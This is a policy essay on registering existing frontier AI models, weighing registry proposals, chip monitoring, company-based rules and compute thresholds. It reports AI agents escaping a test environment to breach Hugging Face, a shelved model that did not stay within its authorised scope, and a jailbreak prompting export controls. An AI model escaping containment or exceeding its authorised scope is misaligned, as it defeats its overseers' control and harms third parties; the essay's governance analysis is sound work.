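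Scher and Thiergart recommend this order of work for hardware. Inspectors first establish where the AI chips are, through self-reports and visits or by following chips from the factory, and then use cameras or devices on the chips to make sure they stay there. Models need something similar because, as Baker and colleagues write, much of the problem of checking any rule is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that a verifier can test them. Their own scheme does this by accounting for the use of large numbers of chips. But a finished model stored on a disk uses no chips, and a few researchers can run it on a small number. A system that monitors chips will therefore detect new frontier models in training but miss the old ones, which is probably the best reason to ask developers to declare them.

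The gap could also undermine a treaty's notice period for withdrawal. Finke considers a compute cap agreed by the NATO states and China, and recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving. That figure depends on how fast an outside rival could catch up by building a data center big enough for a frontier run. The quickest so far took around four months, and the quickest planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. A state with an undeclared model in storage, better than anything the cap allows, would already be ahead when it gave notice, without building anything.

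This argument depends on an agreement to limit future models, which doesn't exist. It also justifies declaring only a list of models and their hashes, because an inspector doesn't need to know where a model is stored to tell whether it is old or new.

### Finding the copies in order to control them

The argument for listing storage sites is based on Scher and Thiergart's proposal to confine a model's weights to a few monitored places, so that a verifier can know of every running copy. A developer would keep the model in the data center where it was trained, or in a few others, all of them registered and very well guarded.

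Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to five years of work. Since the country that runs the data center might want to smuggle out an extra copy, they suggest that states collaborate on security, and they expect continuous monitoring to be necessary.

The other methods Scher and Thiergart consider look harder. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, but current chips may not protect the keys well enough. It could keep a small part of the model's calculation in a monitored data center so that nobody could run the model elsewhere, but this fails if somebody works out how to reproduce the missing part. An international authority could control which models nearly all the world's AI chips may run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to six years away, and think it is probably infeasible for any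 model small enough to run on consumer hardware.

Confining weights to a few sites is easiest for a model that doesn't exist yet, because its developer can keep every checkpoint in one place from the start. The weights of an existing model may already be in research clusters, backups and a cloud partner's servers. Somebody has to find those copies, decide which ones to keep and delete the rest. Declaring the storage sites would be the first step, and if the confinement worked, later declarations would list only a few addresses. The argument fails for open-weight models, because nobody can trace their copies.

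The same list would help an official who wants to shut a model down or make sure its weights are safe. Three events in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how useful it would have been.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive covering two of its newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not identify foreign nationals in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

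On 26 June the department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

A declaration would have changed almost nothing. The government knew which models it meant and whom to write to, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog quotes the letter naming both models. Anthropic controlled access centrally and could cut it off without anyone visiting a data center.

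The dispute was about evidence and law, so a list of storage sites would not have settled it. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and no reason to withdraw a commercial product. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Rasser complained that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds one.

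A declaration might have mattered if a foreign company had held its own copy of the weights. Cutting off Anthropic's users would not have stopped that company from running the model, and officials would have needed to know that the copy existed.

### OpenAI's quarantine

The July breach is a better test because this time a developer tried to secure the weights. AI agents running on two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that only a few of its staff used and that it never meant to release.

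The technical report also confirms the quarantine. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the prototype's family of models was shut down and the weights were locked down. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys.

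On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. The next day, staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which the first sweep had missed and which had little traffic. The public statement may still have been accurate about the prototype. But the company was searching its own machines and had every reason to hurry, and it still took nine days from the first evidence to shut down the last checkpoint it has reported.

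A declaration wouldn't have prevented the breach, which resulted from software flaws and the agents' behaviour. It might have shortened the search if the duty to declare had made OpenAI keep an accurate inventory, but that inventory would have helped whether or not a regulator had a copy.

The regulator's copy of the declaration would have been useful afterwards. OpenAI has not published how many copies of the weights it found or where they were, so outsiders can't compare the copies it locked up with the copies it had. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but hasn't said whether those included the location of the weights. An official with a list of checkpoints from June could have asked about each one. The benefit is modest, and only a declaration that included research checkpoints would have provided it.

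### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July two members of the House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) discussed it alongside the OpenAI breakout and the June export controls. The breach can't have prompted the drafting, because the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsors argue generally that powerful systems can go rogue or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down.

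The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. The duty would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would verify this through an audit, usage data, an on-site inspection or other forensic review. Penalties for violating the emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day.

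The bill contains no duty to list models or storage sites, so an inspector checking a shutdown would have to begin with the company's own account of where the model had been running. A declaration would fill that gap and should take fairly little work to add, because a company that can shut a model down everywhere must already know where it runs. The list would remain useful after the shutdown, because the order preserves the weights and somebody has to keep guarding them.

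It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the July breach, because it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer might reply that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers. Lieu cited hacks by AI models when he urged Congress to pass the bill this year, in an interview reported on 6 August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

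### Models that never reach the public

Most of the reporting duties now in force apply only when a company offers a model to somebody. Scher and Thiergart explain why that leaves a large gap. Outsiders can estimate how capable a public model is by testing it or by looking at its effects on the economy, but they can't do this with a secret model. Two of the most valuable uses of a powerful model, developing more AI and carrying out cyber operations, may also be hard to detect from outside. For such cases, Scher and Thiergart rely instead on spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

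The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence for this concern than any hypothetical case. It involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI built for internal research. OpenAI described the prototype as the more capable of the two, and it did most of the damage. A rule that applies on release would never have required anyone to report the prototype, and the public learned that it existed because agents using it broke into Hugging Face.

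A one-off declaration of existing models drawn up in the spring, however, would have been too early to include the prototype. OpenAI's account implies that the prototype was still in training at some point between May and early July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. Even a duty to report each model within 30 days of finishing it, the CWC's period for a first declaration, might not have produced a filing in time. A declaration would help in a case like this only if developers had to keep it up to date, perhaps with a notice before training ends, as the EU requires for models meant for the market.

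Information alone might not have been enough either. On 27 June OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. They knew much more about the model than any filing would have told an official. A regulator who learned that the prototype existed could have demanded tests or tighter containment, but only with the power to do so and some reason to think this prototype was more worrying than the others on the list.

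Chip monitoring, if states ever build it, would reveal some future unreleased models, because a large training run uses the same hardware whether or not the company plans a release. But it can't reveal a model that a company trained two years ago and has kept private. To learn about such models, states have to ask the developer or hope that someone discloses them.

### Declaring on equal terms

Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust rivals to do the same, because a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. They observe that American and Chinese lawmakers both seem to have retreated from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Under the CWC, every state that joined filed the same kind of declaration within the same 30 days, so none had to declare long before the others. An exchange of model lists could work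 the same way, and might be easier to agree on than a limit on training because nobody would have to stop doing anything.

Finke gives a reason to think states would accept the intrusion, at least in some circumstances. Governments that believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger agreed to inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or as an infringement of sovereignty. Finke assumes that states negotiating a limit on AI would consider the risk comparable. If they did not, the precedent would be much weaker. No agreement between the United States and China requires either country to reveal a model.

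The argument also applies domestically. In June the Commerce Department acted against one company's models, and later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model family. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the congresswoman who is reworking the FRONTIER Act, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who got access. If every large developer had to file a declaration on the same form, at least no company would be the only one to reveal what it has.

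But an exchange of lists builds little trust unless each side can check the other's. Scher and Thiergart write that test results reported by the developers themselves provide "very little confidence" on their own. A self-reported list of models is no better. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared activity as half of the task, and warn that many of the technologies they would use for it have yet to be built or stress-tested.

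The same duty can also burden one country more than another. Finke assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, Beijing would probably learn more from an honest American list, which would include unreleased models, than Washington would from a Chinese one. The disclosure would also stay sensitive for longer than a CWC inventory did, because the models would remain in use. To avoid this, each government could collect the names and storage sites from its own developers and exchange only the hashes, from which a rival could learn the number of models and very little else.

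## The cases for a smaller register and for none

The main published proposals for registering frontier models would require far less than a list of every model, copy and storage site. Other writers want to regulate AI companies or count AI chips, and some lobbyists and legislators would rather add no new duties.

### A confidential register of models on sale

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They thought it undemocratic that only the companies' own people could see what was being built. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology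 publisher.

One proposal would create a national register, run in the United States by a secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy. The developer of any model near or slightly above GPT-4's level would have to file a confidential description of its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The weights would stay with the developer. A company that filed a deceptive description could lose its registration, and it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model.

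Hadfield later worked out the details with three other researchers. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, would have each developer file:

- its legal name, address and emergency contact, with the name of each model version, the date of its release and whether it is still on the market;
- the number of weights and the training compute, each accurate to within 10 per cent;
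- the amount of training data, to within 5 per cent, and the kinds of data, chosen from a list;
- the licence, and whether the public can get the weights, the data or the code;
- an outline of the architecture, the computing capacity behind the model and the name of any cloud provider that serves it;
- the measures that protect the weights, the results of any tests the developer has run, and how it monitors the model after release.

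Similar models could share an entry as a family. A new version would need its own full entry only if it exceeded the best model in its family by about 20 per cent in size, compute, data or score on a test of dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only its name.

Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues want this because a company might weaken the security around an old model, or open it to new users, years after release. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that same month, but McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly deadlines would put constant pressure on companies and add little information about safety.

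The register would not record where the hardware is, partly because such a list could guide thieves and saboteurs and partly because developers would resist. It wouldn't record hashes either. An official could learn which cloud provider a company used to serve its model, but couldn't match the entry to a file on a disk.

Enforcement would rest mainly on customers. A phone maker that built a frontier model into its products would have to check on a public search page that the developer had registered the model, or pay a fine. American pharmacies must similarly check that prescriptions for controlled drugs come from licensed practitioners. Developers that failed to register could also be fined, either a share of annual turnover or an amount for each day. Apart from what the search page showed, the register would stay secret.

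This should work well against a company that sells its model to other businesses. It gives a regulator no leverage over a model without customers, and such a model would have no duty to register, because McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before the public gets access. They argue that earlier filings would be less reliable, since a developer can't report test results for an unfinished model, and that many models never reach the public. They concede that a model can do harm before then, if it gets out of control during testing or someone steals its weights, and they think governments should eventually look into development too. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of this earlier harm.

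One of their own precedents suggests a better trigger for registration. The US Federal Select Agent Program keeps a national database of organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Each must report which agents it handles, who has access to them and how it keeps them secure, and inspectors check the reports. A laboratory must register if it has a listed organism, whether or not it sells anything. A pathogen also resembles a model's weights more closely than an artillery shell does, because a thief who takes a small sample can grow more.

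### Leaving out the models that already exist

McKernon and colleagues wanted the register to start with the next generation of models. They reasoned that existing frontier models had not yet caused major harm, so a threshold just above the best models of 2024 would let governments see the next ones in time and spare developers retroactive work on old ones.

They suggested that developers register any model that passed one of three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data, or 10^12 weights in use at a time (some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token). Llama 3.1 405B, then among the largest models, reaches about 38 per cent of the first threshold, 16 per cent of the second and 40 per cent of the third. A fourth threshold, 10^23 FLOP, applied only to models that were trained mainly on data about a high-risk field such as biological weapons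 or hacking, or that were shown to make such work easier for newcomers. Llama would have to be registered only if someone showed that it made such work easier for newcomers.

This plan made sense in 2024, because a register started then would by now hold two years of frontier models and lack mostly those that have since fallen far behind. But each year of delay exempts more models. A government that set its bar just above the best models of late 2026 would exempt Anthropic's Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype, along with everything older. If states later capped new training, inspectors would have no list of existing models to start from.

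A short form for existing models and a full one for new models would also answer most of the objection to the retroactive work. Most fields in a full entry describe how a developer built and tested a model, and for a model from 2023 somebody would have to find that in old records. Giving only the name, the holder, the hash and whether the model is still in use would take far less effort. There is a precedent for asking about old models, since EU law already applies to those released before August 2025.

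Hadfield continues to support registration. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that most work on governing AI concerns what the rules should be, but that law must also build the systems that make and apply them. Registers of frontier models are one of her three examples, alongside registration for autonomous AI agents and regulatory markets. On this view, a gap in coverage looks less serious, because an office that starts with new models can add old ones later. That is plausible, but waiting won't make weights on a forgotten backup easier to trace.

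### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan doubt that a model is the right thing to regulate. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He and Ramakrishnan want a frontier AI law to apply to a company because of what it spends on developing AI, and to cover the company's activities as a whole.

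Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drugs. A drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after it ships, so regulators approve drugs product by product. A bank's products change all the time, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe bank dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are much more like banks.

Much of their case concerns training compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model does better with more computing power at the time of use, which a training threshold doesn't count. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at mathematics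 and coding.

Counting the compute is also difficult. If a training run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? Does the computing used to generate synthetic training data count? If a developer trains a small model using a more efficient architecture designed by a large one, does the small model take on the large one's status? The European Commission's guidelines settle some of these questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that answers exist, but they worry that the answers will need frequent revision, that American states will answer differently, and that companies will design models to fall just under the threshold.

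Deciding when a model is new is also difficult. Developers fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a duty on each new model either covers every minor change or relies on a definition that soon goes out of date. Some dangers also come from combinations of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological threats, and a weaker model that has some. Together they might pose a serious risk that neither poses alone, and a regulator who assessed them one at a time could miss it.

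Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat businesses under common control as one, which they could use if a company tried to avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Such a split would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act now before Congress also selects developers by their research spending, so this approach has some political support.

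These arguments are stronger against heavy duties attached to each model than against a list. A bad definition would be very expensive if a developer had to run months of tests on every "new" model, but it would do little harm if the developer only had to add a few unnecessary lines to a register. The problem returns if the duty extends to checkpoints and copies, since each fine-tuned version has its own hash and a large laboratory may have thousands of versions.

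A company-based rule could help with existing models. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples would have a covered company regularly disclose any major new capability or dangerous tendency it finds in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying". "Storing" would cover shelved and retired models, and nobody would have to decide which models were old and which were new. A law could require an inventory of models from each of the same companies, which could group the models however they liked as long as they left none out.

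The weak point is that a company can keep its weights after its research spending falls. A developer that ran short of money and stopped training would fall outside the law within a couple of years and still have its models. A firm that bought those models in a bankruptcy sale and trained nothing itself would also be outside the law. The rules on common control wouldn't cover an honest buyer, because it is a separate company. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a wider version of this problem. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread to many actors behind the frontier, limits on possessing powerful models might be called for, at serious risk to personal liberty, and they don't claim to have a good answer. For an inventory, a simpler fix is to keep the duty in place for as long as a company holds the weights and to pass it on to whoever acquires them.

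### Counting chips instead

AI chips are specialised, expensive and bulky in the numbers that frontier training needs. Baker and colleagues considered tracking other things that large AI projects depend on but decided against it, because too many other industries use electricity, and data and algorithms take up so little space that finding them would take much more intrusive inspections. A supporter of chip monitoring could therefore argue that governments should count the hardware and skip an unreliable list of files.

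Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which organisations would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Governments might raise the threshold for declaring a cluster from thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. Universities, small firms and home computers would stay outside the system. Baker and colleagues see this exclusion as partly an advantage because it limits government overreach.

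Even so, developers would have to declare models. A company's declaration of how it used a cluster would include the weights, the training data and the code. Verifiers would test these with technology that keeps them from seeing or copying the contents. The system would cover a model once a large cluster trained it or served it to many users. It would probably cover old models in heavy use, but it would not cover those in storage.

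Small-scale use is a larger gap than it sounds. A low-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B runs on one server, which typically holds eight chips. A hundred such servers, enough for a busy private service, would use 800 chips and still fall below the bar. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even if it doesn't run at scale. Two of their six methods, security features built into the chips and devices that intercept traffic between chips, might detect smaller uses, but people could probably get around both until researchers solve a list of open problems.

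They also expect any fixed limit on computing to become easier to evade as chips improve and algorithms need fewer of them. They would therefore use monitoring to watch the newest capabilities long enough for others to prepare defences. Because of the same trend, running an existing model takes fewer chips each year, so chip monitoring becomes less useful as the model becomes easier to misuse.

### No new duty

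McKernon and colleagues also describe why developers would resist a register. They describe these objections as supporters of a register, and their design tries to meet each one.

The most obvious objection to a register is its cost. Filing takes staff away from research, which burdens small companies more than large ones, and the government needs money and experts to review the filings. These costs look bearable for a short list of models, since the Commerce Department expected only about 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal. They would be much higher for a register of copies, where moving a backup or replacing a server could require an update. Cost is therefore a reason to keep the register small, but a weak reason to have none.

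Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Developers compete on architecture and training data, and a register gathers their secrets in one place, where they could be stolen. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management by hackers based in China, which affected 22.1 million records, and would therefore ask for an architecture description too general for a rival to copy. Hadfield and colleagues would keep filings confidential by law, unlike the public database in the EU's draft law at the time. But even a bare list is of some use to a spy, because it shows that an unreleased model exists and roughly when its developer finished it.

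Developers may also fear that a truthful filing will be used against them. Many have trained on copyrighted works or private data collected from the web, and a detailed account of their sources could invite lawsuits. McKernon and colleagues would at first ask only for the amount and general type of data, not its source or copyright status, though they see copyright tracking as a possible later use of the register. The US constitutional right against self-incrimination doesn't protect corporations, so a company couldn't refuse to file on that ground. A legislature that wanted candid answers could bar the use of filings in copyright cases.

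Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a duty applies only once a developer finds something dangerous in its model, the developer has a reason not to look. A rule that requires a company to declare what it holds, and leaves capabilities to other rules, mostly avoids this problem.

Baker and colleagues quote a senior American legislator who worried that overly aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". This is a reasonable objection to rules that delay a model's release. It is weaker against an inventory of existing models, which delays nothing unless the company has to stop work while it files.

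The hardest objection to dismiss is that a register leads to licensing. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" wherever the public wants licensing. McKernon and colleagues insist that their register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation and shouldn't include licences or mandatory standards. Yet they say it could later support licensing, limits on who may use the most powerful models, compulsory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. A developer who reads both proposals has good reason to expect more rules.

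The 2023 design also comes close to a licence by itself. McKernon and colleagues define a licensing scheme as one that applies before release and lets the authorities take a product off the market if it fails to meet the requirements. Under the 2023 proposal, nobody may use an unregistered model, and an official can take a model off the market by cancelling its registration for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Unlike under a licence, a company would lose its registration for a bad filing and not for an unsafe model, but "inadequate" is vague, and a hostile official could interpret it broadly.

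A declaration of existing models doesn't need that power. A law could punish false or missing entries with fines, leave the model on sale, and state that an entry implies neither approval nor disapproval. This would weaken deterrence somewhat because customers would no longer help enforce the law, though they couldn't have done so for unreleased models. Governments can also control developers without a register, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

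## Which existing models would have to be declared

Any duty to declare models needs a rule for which ones count, and that rule has to work for models finished years ago. A legislature could base the rule on training compute, test performance, or the size of the company that holds the model.

### Counting models by training compute

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. It thinks another 22 fall below the threshold but can't rule them out. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26, the threshold in California's law. The count stops in mid-2025, so it leaves out Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI still described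 Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's test scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was public, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold. The developer can calculate the figure much more accurately from its training logs, which is a good reason to require it to file one.

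Two forecasts from spring 2025 give an idea of how fast a register would grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that the world's total AI computing will grow about fourfold a year. It assumes that 30 to 40 per cent of that computing will train models for release, and divides this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead extrapolates the size of the largest training run, the number of models close to it in size and the total number of notable models each year.

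| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90 per cent confidence interval, while Epoch AI's come from a pessimistic and an optimistic scenario. The forecasts roughly agree. If the count grows steadily between Epoch AI's two middle figures, it would reach about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

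An office could keep a list of 165 models in a spreadsheet. Even at 10^23 FLOP, above which the European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models in May 2025. But the EU's systemic-risk threshold also triggers testing, risk assessment and security duties, so governments there have good reason to care how many models it covers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, supported a revision.

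The Commission has moved slowly. An internal note from early 2026 kept the threshold review among that year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the other systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

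A higher threshold would suit the EU's purpose, but it would make the list a poor record of existing models. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude 31 of Epoch AI's 33 models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why compute is becoming a worse guide to capability

The EU's legislators expected the threshold to go out of date. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

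Developers keep finding ways to get more from each training run. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. More recent models are harder to judge. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of general capability with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run of mid-2026, a year after Grok 4, would have used roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but the largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading developers have trained much bigger models without disclosing the figures or have improved their models without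 much bigger runs.

Training compute also doesn't include the extra computing power that models such as o1 use each time they answer. Epoch AI doesn't infer the training compute of these models from test scores, because the extra thinking inflates the scores. It believes that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 operations. Running models this way is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Old models can benefit too, since their owners can now afford to let them attempt a task hundreds of times and keep the best result.

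Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models trained on answers from its large reasoning model, R1, and reported that the two biggest performed about as well as o1-mini. One of those started from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and Epoch AI puts the training compute of Llama-3 70B just under 10^25 operations. Since the EU count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, a distilled model of this size can stay unreported.

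At the same time, 10^25 FLOP has become an ordinary amount of computation for the biggest laboratories. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Running at a third of that speed, that many chips could repeat GPT-4's training, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in about ten hours. If a rule covered every unreleased run above 10^25 FLOP, one company's experiments could therefore produce more entries than the number of models above that threshold that Epoch AI has found worldwide.

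A fixed compute threshold covers more and more unremarkable models while missing some small but capable ones. The omissions are the more serious problem for a register.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 models in a typical year up to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. GPT-4 falls below the threshold when compared with Grok 4, but it was probably the largest run to date when OpenAI trained it. A register should therefore compare each model with the largest run at the time its training ended, and never remove a model that qualified. Epoch AI's main database, *AI Models*, similarly defines frontier models as those in the top ten by compute when they came out.

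### Testing models that already exist

A capability threshold would list a model because of what it can do, which is closer to what governments worry about. McKernon and colleagues would have developers file the results of tests they have already run. A model from 2023 may have no results on the abilities that matter now, such as long hacking tasks, so somebody would have to test it again.

The easiest tests are sets of questions with known answers. Epoch AI uses scores on several, including MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The tester loads the weights onto a server, asks the model each question and checks the answers. Answering 2,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each would take four million tokens and cost $40, assuming a price of $10 per million. The scores are good enough to rank old models by general ability, provided the questions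 weren't in their training data. They are much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone break into a power company.

Hacking tests take more work, because the model has to use tools on a practice network over many steps. A model from 2023 may do badly in a simple setup and much better once engineers write software that keeps track of its progress, or give it a week of further training. A low score is therefore evidence about one model in one setup, and it can go out of date even if the weights don't change. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons can cost far more. The most convincing ones compare people who have the model with people who don't, and the testers first need a version that doesn't refuse to answer.

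The developer is the obvious one to pay for testing. It has the weights, and the EU already makes providers evaluate their systemic-risk models at their own expense. But a developer that designs and scores its own test has an interest in a low score, and a government institute that tested the model instead would need access to the weights and taxpayer funding. Some companies would rather delete a retired model that earns nothing than pay to test it. Supporters of tight control might welcome that, but researchers who study old models would lose them.

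A capability threshold also depends on an existing list of models to test. Officials can find public models through the news, but they can't order a test of a model they have never heard of. Capability tests are therefore better for adding a strong small model to a register, or for deciding which entries deserve more attention, than for creating the register.

### Using the developer's size

A size threshold avoids most of these measurements. Epoch AI's list of 33 models roughly shows what it would cover. The five developers whose chip use Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) account for 23 of the models. The other ten come from ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, the French company Mistral, the Chinese company Z.ai, Saudi Aramco and the Californian start-up Inflection. ByteDance and Nvidia would presumably pass the threshold Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, a billion dollars of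 yearly AI research spending. It is less certain that Mistral and Aramco would.

Inflection may be an example of a company that has kept its weights after its research spending fell. It trained two models at around 10^25 FLOP, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. A law could cover most such companies by applying to any that has passed the spending threshold in any year since 2022, and to anyone who holds a model above a compute threshold.

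Company spending and training compute work better together than alone. Spending is a good way to identify the few companies that must search their storage and sign a declaration, and compute is a workable way to decide which files they must list. A threshold of 10^26 operations, or one that changes over time, would exclude most of their unreleased research runs. The combination still misses small distilled models and needs rules for files whose status is unclear.

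### Old, shelved and retired models

The starting date matters more for a register of models than for most laws. The 2024 proposal to register only the next generation exempts more models with each year of delay, while a fixed date in the past, like the CWC's 1946, covers the same models whenever the law passes. GPT-4 appears to be the oldest model on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI finished training it in August 2022. A rule covering models finished since 1 January 2022 would therefore include every model publicly known to pass 10^25. Companies would have to search about five years of records, compared with half a century under the CWC.

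Unreleased models are harder to define than old ones, because "unreleased" covers everything from a failed experiment to a finished product. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A register limited to released models would omit Astra, even though the test results that stopped its release are also why officials are interested in it.

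The EU rule might not make the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra visible either. A plan to release it in Europe could have required a notice during training. But if it grew out of the large training run behind GPT-6 Astra, one notice could cover both models, and GPT-6.1 Astra might not be named in the file.

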